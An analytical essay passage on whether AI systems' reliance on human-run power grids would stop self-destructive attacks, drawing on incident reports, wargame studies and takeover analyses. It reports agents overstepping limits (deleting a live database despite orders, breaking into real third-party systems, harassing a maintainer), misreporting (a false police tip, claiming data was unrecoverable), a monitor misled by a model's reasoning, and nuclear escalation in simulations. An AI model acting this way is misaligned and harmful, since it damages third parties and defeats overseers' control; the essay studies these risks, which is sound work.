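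The second AI is following the decision rule with a wrong number, as an overconfident AI does. Showing it the true state of its backup power should stop it. The first AI already has the right number, so better information wouldn't stop it.

A second opinion helps with the erratic AI but not with the mistaken one. If each copy of the erratic AI wrongly approves a shutdown once in 1,000 times, and the copies err independently, two copies would both approve it only once in a million. Two copies of the mistaken AI would agree with each other. Shen and Yao show mathematically that if a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, taking more votes from it makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

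Asking a model to check its own answers may not help much either. When Qwen3-8B's final answer differed from one it had given partway through its reasoning, Shen and Yao had it choose between the two. It chose the final answer more than 95% of the time. On one set of questions, it never chose the earlier answer when that answer was right and the final one was wrong. Adding three different models, which answered without seeing the first model's answers, raised average accuracy by about two to three percentage points.

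Real systems are likely to be erratic in some situations and consistently mistaken in others. In the 87-task tests, about a quarter of the tasks produced most of Sonnet's variation, and its score on the typical task hardly changed between attempts. If a second copy of the same model reviewed an AI's decision to disconnect grid equipment, it would catch many random slips. Catching a mistake that all the copies share would take a different model or a person.

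## Misjudging the consequences of an action

An AI that behaves consistently, judges its chances well and wants to survive could still cut off its own power because it didn't foresee the effects of an action. It might intend only limited damage, or none. If it thinks it is fixing a fault or briefly delaying a rival, it has no reason to check whether its action threshold has been met.

An AI could harm infrastructure it depends on because damage spreads further than it expects, a shortcut destroys something it needs, it mistakes a real setting for a test, or people or other AIs respond in a way it didn't predict. People caused the best-documented case of spreading damage. AI agents have already made small versions of the other mistakes, mostly while trying to finish a task and with no hostile aim. These failures are evidence of the kinds of errors AI systems make, but not of how likely a catastrophe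 is.

### Damage that spreads through connected systems

On June 27, 2017, malicious software later named NotPetya began wiping computers in Ukraine. Attackers had hidden it in an update to a program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file their taxes. The US and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Once inside a company's network, the software copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions, whatever country the machines were in. Within hours, it spread around the world through the networks of multinational firms with offices in Ukraine.

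One victim was Maersk, a Danish company with close to a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk had lost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network except one, in Ghana. That copy survived because a power cut had happened to take the office offline. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Another victim was Rosneft, an oil company that the Russian state controls.

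The attackers may not have cared how far the software spread, so they may not have miscalculated. Attackers can also limit this kind of damage. Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, reached many thousands of other computers but did them little harm, because its makers designed it to act only on one specific arrangement of equipment. Maersk was able to rebuild its network in about ten days because its staff were alive and able to travel, and most of the world still had electricity.

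Recovery is harder when the damage reaches the services that repairs depend on. Grid operators balance supply and demand using measurements sent over communications networks. Those networks need electricity, and many cell towers have backup batteries that last only a few hours. Data centers need both, along with cooling. Most have diesel generators, but refueling them depends on fuel depots and truck drivers, who also need power and phones. After a complete blackout, most power stations can't restart without electricity from outside. Crews have to start the few that can and then reconnect the rest in stages, which takes constant communication.

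These dependencies can be circular. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, grid companies cut off some customers to keep the grid from collapsing. Some of those customers turned out to be facilities that supplied natural gas to power stations, so the cuts reduced the fuel available for generating electricity.

A simple model shows why the total damage is so hard to predict. Suppose each system that fails brings down *R* others on average. One initial failure then leads to

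1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

failures in all, as long as *R* is below 1. If *R* is 0.5, the total is 2. If *R* is 0.9, it is 10. An AI that estimated *R* at 0.5 when it was really 0.9 would therefore expect only a fifth of the actual damage. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the failures can continue until they run out of connected systems.

Real networks are less uniform than this, and engineers build in barriers that stop many failures from spreading. But the model suggests that an AI that is only moderately wrong about how systems are connected could be very wrong about the result of its action. The action might also raise *R*. For example, if the AI disabled a communications link to delay a rival company, grid operators who relied on the same link might be unable to monitor several substations, and a fault they would normally have contained could then spread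 to the AI's own data center.

### Shortcuts that remove something the AI needs

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, sent an agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the password secret, and later asked it to delete the email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it raised the possibility of wiping its whole email setup, and she approved this twice.

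The agent wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's server, and the agent had lost its own access to email until its owner reinstalled the setup by hand. The agent had asked for confirmation, but from the person who wanted the email gone rather than the owner, who would lose the account. Shapira and colleagues point out that it could have suggested changing the password instead.

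The participant had pushed hard for this outcome, and the experiment was designed to find out which failures are possible, not how often they happen. Other agents have made similar mistakes when nobody was trying to cause them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 on a hacking exercise in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to retrieve a piece of data from a target computer. The model accidentally gave the target a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. The model recognized this and tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from quitting. It then broke into an unrelated third party's computer, which it took to be part of the exercise.

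Coding agents have also deleted live databases. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It told him the data couldn't be restored, though he restored it himself. So the agent misjudged both what its command would do and whether anyone could undo it. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from the live ones.

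In each of these cases, the AI's action had effects it had not considered. An AI running a regional power grid could make the same mistake. If told to reduce demand quickly, it might disconnect an industrial site without checking what was there, and the site might include the pumps that cool the AI's own data center. A human engineer could make this mistake too, and grid companies have procedures to prevent it. The danger grows if companies let AIs skip those procedures to save time.

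The agents' mistakes did little lasting harm because people reinstalled the email and restored the database. An AI that got used to having its errors repaired might not notice when an action would also remove the people who make the repairs.

### Taking a real setting for a test

Developers test dangerous skills in simulated settings, so an AI often has to work out whether the systems it can affect are real. If it mistakes a real power station for a simulated one, its need for electricity won't deter it from wrecking the station, because it won't expect to lose power.

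Let *r* be the AI's estimate of the chance that the setting is real. Suppose an act brings a gain *G* either way but does damage *D*, as the AI values it, only if the setting is real. The AI acts when

*G* > *r* × *D*.

If *r* is 0.05, the damage has to be at least 20 times the gain to deter it.

Claude Mythos 5 gave this figure when Anthropic questioned it about one of the hacking exercises. The model was told to break into a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The model published a malicious software package in a public collection used by programmers worldwide, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new packages. The model then used credentials from one of those machines to enter a real company's database.

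Throughout, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic later replayed part of the record, stopped the replay, and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. It gave an estimate of 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. At those probabilities, the damage would have to be 50 to 100 times the gain for the risk to outweigh it.

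In July 2026, Anthropic described the incident as closer to an operational failure, in which the model had believed it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic doubted this account. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the model received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system, but the model had clearly done so only about 1% of the time during the incident. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. With this evidence, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as without it.

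The model could recognize the evidence, but that wasn't enough to change what it did. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. But after a plain statement that the target was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems the exercise covered made the model stop immediately 90% of the time if the reminder had just arrived, but only 40% if it had arrived three turns earlier.

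An AI that is simply wrong about its backup power should stop when it sees the correct figures, but one that reasons like Mythos 5 might explain them away. Its reasoning might also mislead whoever was monitoring it. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reads a model's reasoning along with its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did in the incident, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. When the monitor saw the same actions without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.

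Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a different mistake when it came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one it was supposed to attack. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had included it in the exercise, so it downloaded user data and deleted a user's account. Evidence that the company was real made no difference to the attacks, but a notice that access was not permitted greatly reduced them, so correcting an AI's mistake requires knowing which of its beliefs is wrong.

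An internal Anthropic model tried to find out whether its surroundings were real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later recognized the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic then changed the instructions to let the model quit without penalty if the exercise broke down, and it quit every time, soon after losing its original target. Giving AIs an easy way to abandon a task might therefore prevent some of this harm. That option would have suited the version of Opus 4.6 that kept trying to give up.

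Mythos 5 caused a similar incident in July 2026 at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. Its actions affected real people and organizations, although AISI says they caused no real-world harm.

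*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies gave similar results. A false belief that everything is a test therefore explains only part of this behavior.

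In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) likewise found that an attacker's messages could get Grok 4.7 to shut off a simulated crew's life support, usually after it had remarked that its setting was a simulation. These tests don't show whether the models would do the same if they wrongly believed that a real setting was simulated.

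Even an unbiased AI could mistake a real power grid for a test. If 999 of every 1,000 occasions on which an AI seems to control a grid are tests, then before it looks at any details, it should put the chance that the current one is real at 0.1%. The more such tests developers run, the more reasonable it becomes for the AI to treat a real grid as another test. This doesn't always make the AI more dangerous, because one that wants to pass will behave well when it suspects a test. The risk is greatest if it thinks that the test requires it to cause damage, as in a hacking exercise, or that nothing it does will count.

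Most unintended actions are less dramatic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models running commands on other organizations' servers, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the hacking incidents. The news agency IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The model had no such memory, and the police who received the tip were investigating a real death, whatever the model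 took the form to be.

### Misreading how others will respond

An AI might correctly predict the physical effects of an action and still be wrong about how people or other AIs will react. For example, it might cause a brief outage, expecting its developer to give in and cancel plans to retrain it. The developer might instead shut down every data center where the AI runs.

Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The attack was widely publicized and is unlikely to have made other maintainers more willing to accept the agent's work.

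Researchers have studied escalation on a larger scale by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), simulated eight imaginary nations, with copies of the same model controlling all eight in each run. On each of 14 turns, the nations chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested, which are now long out of date, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

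In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models at a time played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced their intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that reached 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions, not the scores.

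The models usually predicted each other fairly well, but when they underestimated an opponent, they were off by an average of 135 to 179 points. On Payne's scale, 150 points separate the threat of a strategic nuclear strike from all-out nuclear war. Some of the worst mistakes came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it was losing and time was running out. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that none would come.

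The opponent also backed down after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats, shows of force and strikes. Once a player had used tactical nuclear weapons, this fell to 18%. Suppose an AI makes a threat, and gains 1 if its opponent backs down but loses 1 if it doesn't. If the AI expects a 60% chance of success, it will calculate an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the true chance is 25%, the expected value is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. The AI would be better off doing nothing, but it would find this out only after the conflict had grown.

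Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one, without telling the opponent it was an accident. This happened at least once in 86% of games. GPT-5.2 started an all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other. It had meant to stop short of total war, but it had escalated so far, especially in the first case, that one accident was enough to start one.

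These results are limited evidence of how AIs would behave in a real crisis. The study included only 21 games and three models, which newer ones have since replaced. Payne's instructions gave one side a risk-taking leader, and every game produced a winner. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios' other details. A nuclear war in the game also didn't switch off the models that started it. The models sometimes saw the danger clearly. In one game, Claude recognized that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a planned attack, and chose to de-escalate. Still, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

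People who saw an AI damage the grid would face the same problem as the players who couldn't recognize an accident. The AI could say that it had blacked out a city by mistake, but a hostile AI could say the same. Cutting off its power might be sensible, but an AI that expected this would have little left to gain by cooperating, which would lower its action threshold. A mistake could therefore give the AI a new reason to attack deliberately.

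## Whether a system this flawed could cause a catastrophe

Defenders of the dependence argument can accept that some AIs will be overconfident, short-sighted or erratic, and reply that those AIs will also be weak. An AI that can't work out that it needs power plants seems unlikely to defeat the people who run them. One reader of Heninger's essay for AI Impacts argued similarly that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would probably foresee losing the support it needs and avoid such an obvious mistake. The reader wasn't certain, though, because AI systems so far have combined superhuman skill in narrow areas with very inhuman ways of failing.

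This defense assumes that as AIs become more able to cause a catastrophe, they also become better at judging their own position, which includes noticing that they depend on people and acting on that knowledge. If no AI could gain the ability without the judgment, miscalculation would only ever cause small accidents.

### How closely the abilities would have to match

Suppose destructive ability and judgment vary among AIs along bell curves with a correlation of 0.8, so an AI that is strong in one is usually strong in the other. Suppose also that causing a catastrophe takes destructive ability two standard deviations above average, and that an AI overlooks its dependence if its judgment is below average. Among AIs with just enough destructive ability, judgment then averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for all AIs, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The mean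 for all AIs is therefore 1.6 / 0.6 ≈ 2.7 of this group's standard deviations below the group's own mean, so only about 0.4% of the group have below-average judgment and overlook their dependence.

The share with below-average judgment changes a great deal under other assumptions:

| Correlation between the abilities | If a catastrophe takes ability 1 standard deviation above average | If it takes 2 |
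|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 0.002% |

Nobody has measured this correlation, so the figures only illustrate the logic. A close link between the abilities protects people well if a catastrophe is hard to cause, although 0.4% of 1,000 AIs is still four AIs. It protects them much less if a catastrophe takes only moderate ability, because moderately able AIs are more likely to have poor judgment.

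Most of the errors that could lead an AI to a self-destructive attack don't come from ignorance of what it needs. Realizing that computers need electricity takes almost no intelligence, and any current chatbot can explain that power plants need workers, so there is good reason to doubt that a dangerous AI would be unaware of these things. But an overconfident AI may know that the grid needs workers and think it can replace them, and a short-sighted one may know that its chips will wear out and not care. An AI can also fail to apply what it knows. Claude Mythos 5 could recognize signs of a real system but mostly passed over them while it was working.

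A single system's abilities also vary widely. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet some of the strongest models still overrated their own work in Cole and colleagues' engineering tests. This may be partly because a computer can check a proof but not an AI's guess about whether it would outlive its operators.

titotal, the blogger who expects the least cautious AI to attack first, points out that people are uneven too. Isaac Newton spent much of his time on alchemy and biblical numerology, and Brian Josephson, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, believed in psychokinesis. titotal doesn't suggest that foolish beliefs are common among very intelligent people, only that intelligence doesn't rule them out. An AI could likewise be superhuman at mathematics and as bad as a foolish person at geopolitics. If anything, human examples may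 understate the problem. Few brilliant people are confused about whether they need food, because evolution shaped human minds to keep their owners alive, and AI systems have no such history.

However, an AI would need more than mathematical skill to overthrow humanity. It would have to predict how people would respond, keep its plans secret and carry them out over a long period. An AI with good judgment about these things would probably also have good judgment about its power supply. The defense is therefore fairly convincing for a planned takeover, but weaker for destruction that needs little planning.

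### Why destroying takes less skill than sustaining

A power grid runs only while many different things go right, and an attacker can choose which of them to disrupt. Suppose a grid depends on 50 separate jobs. An AI with a 98% chance of doing each job properly for a year would have only a 0.98^50 ≈ 36% chance of getting through the year without a failure. A much less able AI, with a 5% chance of disrupting any one job, would have a 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92% chance of disrupting at least one if it tried all 50.

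Real grids are sturdier than this, because operators run them so that the loss of any single large component shouldn't cause a blackout. If bringing down the grid took two failures, the second AI would succeed about 72% of the time. In practice, people would also notice the failed attempts and try to stop the AI. Even so, an AI might be able to wreck a grid long before it could run one.

Repairs also tend to be slower than attacks. US senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warn in a letter that AI can help attackers exploit software weaknesses faster than many organizations can respond (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). They add that testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months and may disrupt essential services.

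An AI needs even less skill to cause a catastrophe if people connect it to something dangerous. titotal remarks that a programmable calculator could kill billions if someone hooked it up to nuclear launch systems. People can also do the damage themselves by acting on an AI's mistake. In the spring of 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because a chatbot had misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the close call "almost started a war" (Ruberry, 2026, *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*).

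Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) summarizes an opinion article by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who argue that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and overlook the more immediate danger of unreliable AI in high-stakes settings. Nobody had independently confirmed the reported incident when the article appeared. If the account is right, the chatbot did not need to outwit anyone, because the military already had the ships and weapons.

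Another reader of Heninger's essay asked about the most harm that the weakest system could plausibly cause. The reader was looking for AIs "capable enough to cause harm" but not capable enough to protect their own interests, because these might arrive sooner than a competent enemy. They compared the likely result to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war.

In the reader's scenario, someone builds a successor to ChaosGPT, an AI agent that a user told in 2023 to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences. It gains control of a large share of the world's computers, communications and power, with dire results for people. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to reach the right staff, but nobody is there to answer and the phones don't work. The AI gradually fails, along with everything else that relied on people.

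It is hard to believe that this AI could seize so much equipment and hold it against people who want it back, because that would take the kind of foresight it lacks. The scenario is more plausible if people had already put the AI in charge of the equipment, or if the AI did the damage in a single burst before anyone could respond.

### RAND's study of extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, studied the most extreme outcome, human extinction. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could succeed and set aside whether it would try. They considered how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change.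 They counted a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction only if it killed every human.

The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because there are so many people, spread so widely.

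The team could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens, but the AI would have difficulty killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities would also isolate themselves once they knew about the disease, and the AI would have to reach them.

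The researchers came closest to disproving their hypothesis with climate-altering gases. According to their study, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, releasing enough of the most potent gases could make the planet uninhabitable. But they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this. It would have to organize chemical production on a huge scale and hide it from everyone.

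The researchers concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade or deceive people for long enough to succeed, and keep operating without human maintainers.

The fourth requirement resembles the dependence argument, but it doesn't rely on the AI foreseeing its own end. In RAND's analysis, an AI that attacked anyway would fail, because the equipment it runs on would almost certainly shut down before the attack was complete. This applies equally to an AI that is overconfident, erratic or indifferent to its survival.

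Vermeer also writes that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". This is reassuring about an AI that causes damage as a side effect or through a random error, since it would have no reason to pursue the last survivors. It is less relevant to an overconfident AI, which might intend to kill everyone and be mistaken only about what would happen to it afterwards. The claim also covers only extinction, not lesser catastrophes. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. A less skeptical officer might have helped start a nuclear war by accident.

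A nonprofit that works on existential risk objected that RAND had set the wrong test, because an AI doesn't have to kill everyone to take control. Germany forced the Netherlands to surrender in 1940 by bombing Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. The group argued that an AI in control could then bring about extinction by any means and at any pace. It also saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND had studied. In an online discussion of this reply, one reader defended RAND, saying it had chosen its narrow scope deliberately and had not tried to reassure people about nuclear war.

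The reply is persuasive about a capable AI, and Cotra similarly warns that an AI could hold power while still relying on people. The reply is weaker when applied to a flawed AI. Germany had an army and a civil administration ready to run the Netherlands after the surrender. An AI that had misjudged what it needed might frighten a government into surrendering and then lose its electricity because it had no workable plan for keeping the power stations staffed.

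### Scales of harm, and damage that stops the attacker

Extinction is therefore a poor measure of the danger from a flawed AI. An earlier RAND assessment (2024) of threats such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts distinguishes global catastrophe from extinction, and the difference matters even more here. In the table below, *collapse* means that government, trade and industry stop working across most of the world but some people survive.

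| Scale of harm | Could a flawed AI cause it? | Would losing its own power prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local disruption, such as a regional blackout | Yes, if it controls important equipment | No, the harm comes too quickly |
| Mass death, in the millions | Plausibly, if it has access to weapons or vital services, or if people act on its errors | Only in part |
| Collapse | Less likely, since damage would have to spread through many regions faster than people could repair it | Only in part |
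| Extinction | Very unlikely while it depends on people | Yes, in most scenarios |

These are rough judgments, and the middle two rows are the most uncertain. The judgment about extinction has some independent support. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, finds that extinction would take events that have been very improbable in the past or have no precedent, though the review also stresses how uncertain the whole subject is.

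An AI that brings down the grid limits its own attack, because its data centers soon run out of backup power, but the blackout can keep killing people after the AI has stopped running. Suppose the AI has fuel for three days and directly causes 1,000 deaths on each of them. Suppose the blackout lasts 60 days and causes another 500 deaths a day as hospitals, water supplies and heating fail. The AI would kill 3,000 people directly and the blackout would kill 30,000. About 86% of all these deaths would come after the AI had stopped.

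Extinction is different because the final stage needs an attacker that is still active. If a disaster left 800,000 people alive, the AI would have to find and kill more than 99% of them to bring the number down to a few thousand. The survivors would be scattered and hiding, and the AI would have to hunt them after the power stations had lost their staff.

Some kinds of harm weaken this limit. An AI that attacked people first and left the power grid intact could keep running for as long as the surviving workers stayed on the job. Copies with their own solar panels might last longer. Gases that remain in the atmosphere for centuries would keep warming the planet without further action by the AI, but it would first need working factories, and probably years of secrecy, to make them.

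According to the RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable, a much smaller population living amid the ruins would be less able to withstand the next natural catastrophe. An AI that shut itself down along with everything else could therefore still leave the survivors at high risk of extinction.

### Warning shots

If an attack stops itself early or fails for another reason, people can still learn from it. A *warning shot* is a failed or limited attack, or a limited accident, that alerts people to a danger before it becomes unstoppable. If warning shots reliably led to better protection, small miscalculations by early AIs would make large ones by later AIs less likely.

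titotal expects a strong response. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to two decades of stricter airport security, and the Chernobyl accident held back nuclear power for decades. titotal thinks people would react at least as strongly to an AI that deliberately killed someone, and possibly to a well-meaning AI that killed by mistake. The company responsible might call it a glitch, but titotal doubts that the public would care about the distinction. On this view, people should prepare defenses against weak attackers and use each failed attack to build support for drastic safety measures, so that nobody ever builds an AI that could win.

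Clumsy failures can also make people feel safe. Futurism treated ChaosGPT largely as a joke. The agent tried to recruit another AI agent, which replied that it stood for peace, and ChaosGPT produced little besides a combative Twitter account. titotal accepts that the earliest attacker would probably be as bad at attacking as at judging its chances, and that people might conclude there was nothing to fear. But titotal expects this false reassurance to be a problem only if hostile AIs are few, because a series of increasingly strong attacks would change people's minds.

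Accidents may not get worse gradually. When the harm depends mainly on what an AI has access to, the same kind of error can delete a small company's records one month and black out a region the next. People can also get used to errors that do no serious harm. Foam insulation struck the space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem until a piece of foam fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

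The AI incidents of 2026 give some idea of how companies and governments respond to failures that do little lasting harm. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI labs moved fast to lock down their systems after agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems that summer, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. Labs including Anthropic and OpenAI have also reportedly drawn up contingency plans for a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*).

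The US government moved more slowly at first. In August it finalized a framework for testing the most advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was voluntary and that the White House had not published it. That month, three senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

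The administration became more active in October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House then moved to require reporting. A week later, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force had started work and told AI labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

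These measures are evidence that harmless failures don't always reassure people, but they fall far short of what titotal expects after a serious attack. Under the October measures, companies were asked to tell the government more, a much smaller step than stopping development, even though researchers were by then calling for a slowdown. The incidents mostly involved intrusions and false submissions rather than deaths, so they don't show how governments would respond to an AI that killed people.

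The public argument was partly about the distinction that titotal expected people to ignore. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objected that talk of "rogue" agents treats software like a person and obscures the real issues. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argued that the word lets companies avoid responsibility. OpenAI's agents had entered outside databases, some of them belonging to the Australian and US governments, and Higgins saw no sign that the company had restricted them from doing so. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions and gave it authority. Calling an incident a company's mistake didn't make these critics less concerned.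 But it may lead to remedies such as lawsuits and tighter permissions, which would help more against accidents than against an AI that was hiding its aims.

For a near miss to serve as a warning, people outside the company also have to learn of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report near misses in any instrument it surveyed. Many jurisdictions rely on older rules written for other purposes, such as protecting personal data or keeping financial services running. These rules may not cover a serious AI incident that breaches no data and interrupts no service. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines a near miss but leaves the provider to assess whether it matters enough to act on.

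Even a large attack might not be recognizable as the work of an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise run four times at RAND. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, an AI or someone else. Many also thought that current capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI had already spread so widely.

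The participants wanted faster ways to analyze an attack, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. An AI that blacked out its own data center could make the attack harder to analyze, because investigators might have to recover its records from damaged machines while officials were already deciding whom to blame.

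## How much of the optimistic case assumes a rational adversary

Some reasons for optimism about AI takeover depend on the AI having a motive not to attack. They hold only for a *rational adversary*, one that has stable aims and sound estimates and acts only when doing so serves its aims. Other reasons depend on obstacles that would make an attack fail whatever the AI was thinking. Only the obstacles are reliable against an AI that is overconfident, short-sighted or erratic.

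### Reasons that work through the AI's judgment

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard takes the dependence argument further than most. An AI that wanted to protect itself would have to list everything it relies on, starting with data centers and power stations, then the factories that make fans and cables, and eventually the people guarding a cobalt mine in the Congo. The list never ends, so the AI can't know which change would kill it. apxhard concludes that a self-aware AI would avoid large changes and keep people happy, and that replacing everyone with robots in one untested step would be "insane" from the AI's own point of view.

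Hidden dependencies are a good reason for caution, but only for an AI that recognizes the risk. They also make a careless AI more likely to destroy itself, and much else with it. apxhard makes a similar point, writing that a more powerful system is more likely to kill itself by accident unless it is very conservative.

Another restraint is the threat of shutdown, which the commenter on Lukas Gloor's post combined with dependence. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), explains that one actor deters another by convincing it that the expected punishment outweighs the expected value of the act. Deterrence therefore depends on how bad and how likely the target thinks the punishment would be. Suppose an act is worth 1 to an AI and shutdown would be a loss of 5. If the AI knows it has a 50% chance of getting caught, it expects to lose 2.5 and holds back. If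 it mistakenly puts the chance at 10%, it expects to lose 0.5 and goes ahead.

The target may also see the punishment differently from the side that threatens it. Jervis describes how President Theodore Roosevelt warned the two factions in a Cuban conflict that he would send in troops if they raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they started raiding. An AI that wants to get out of a task might similarly see little harm in a shutdown.

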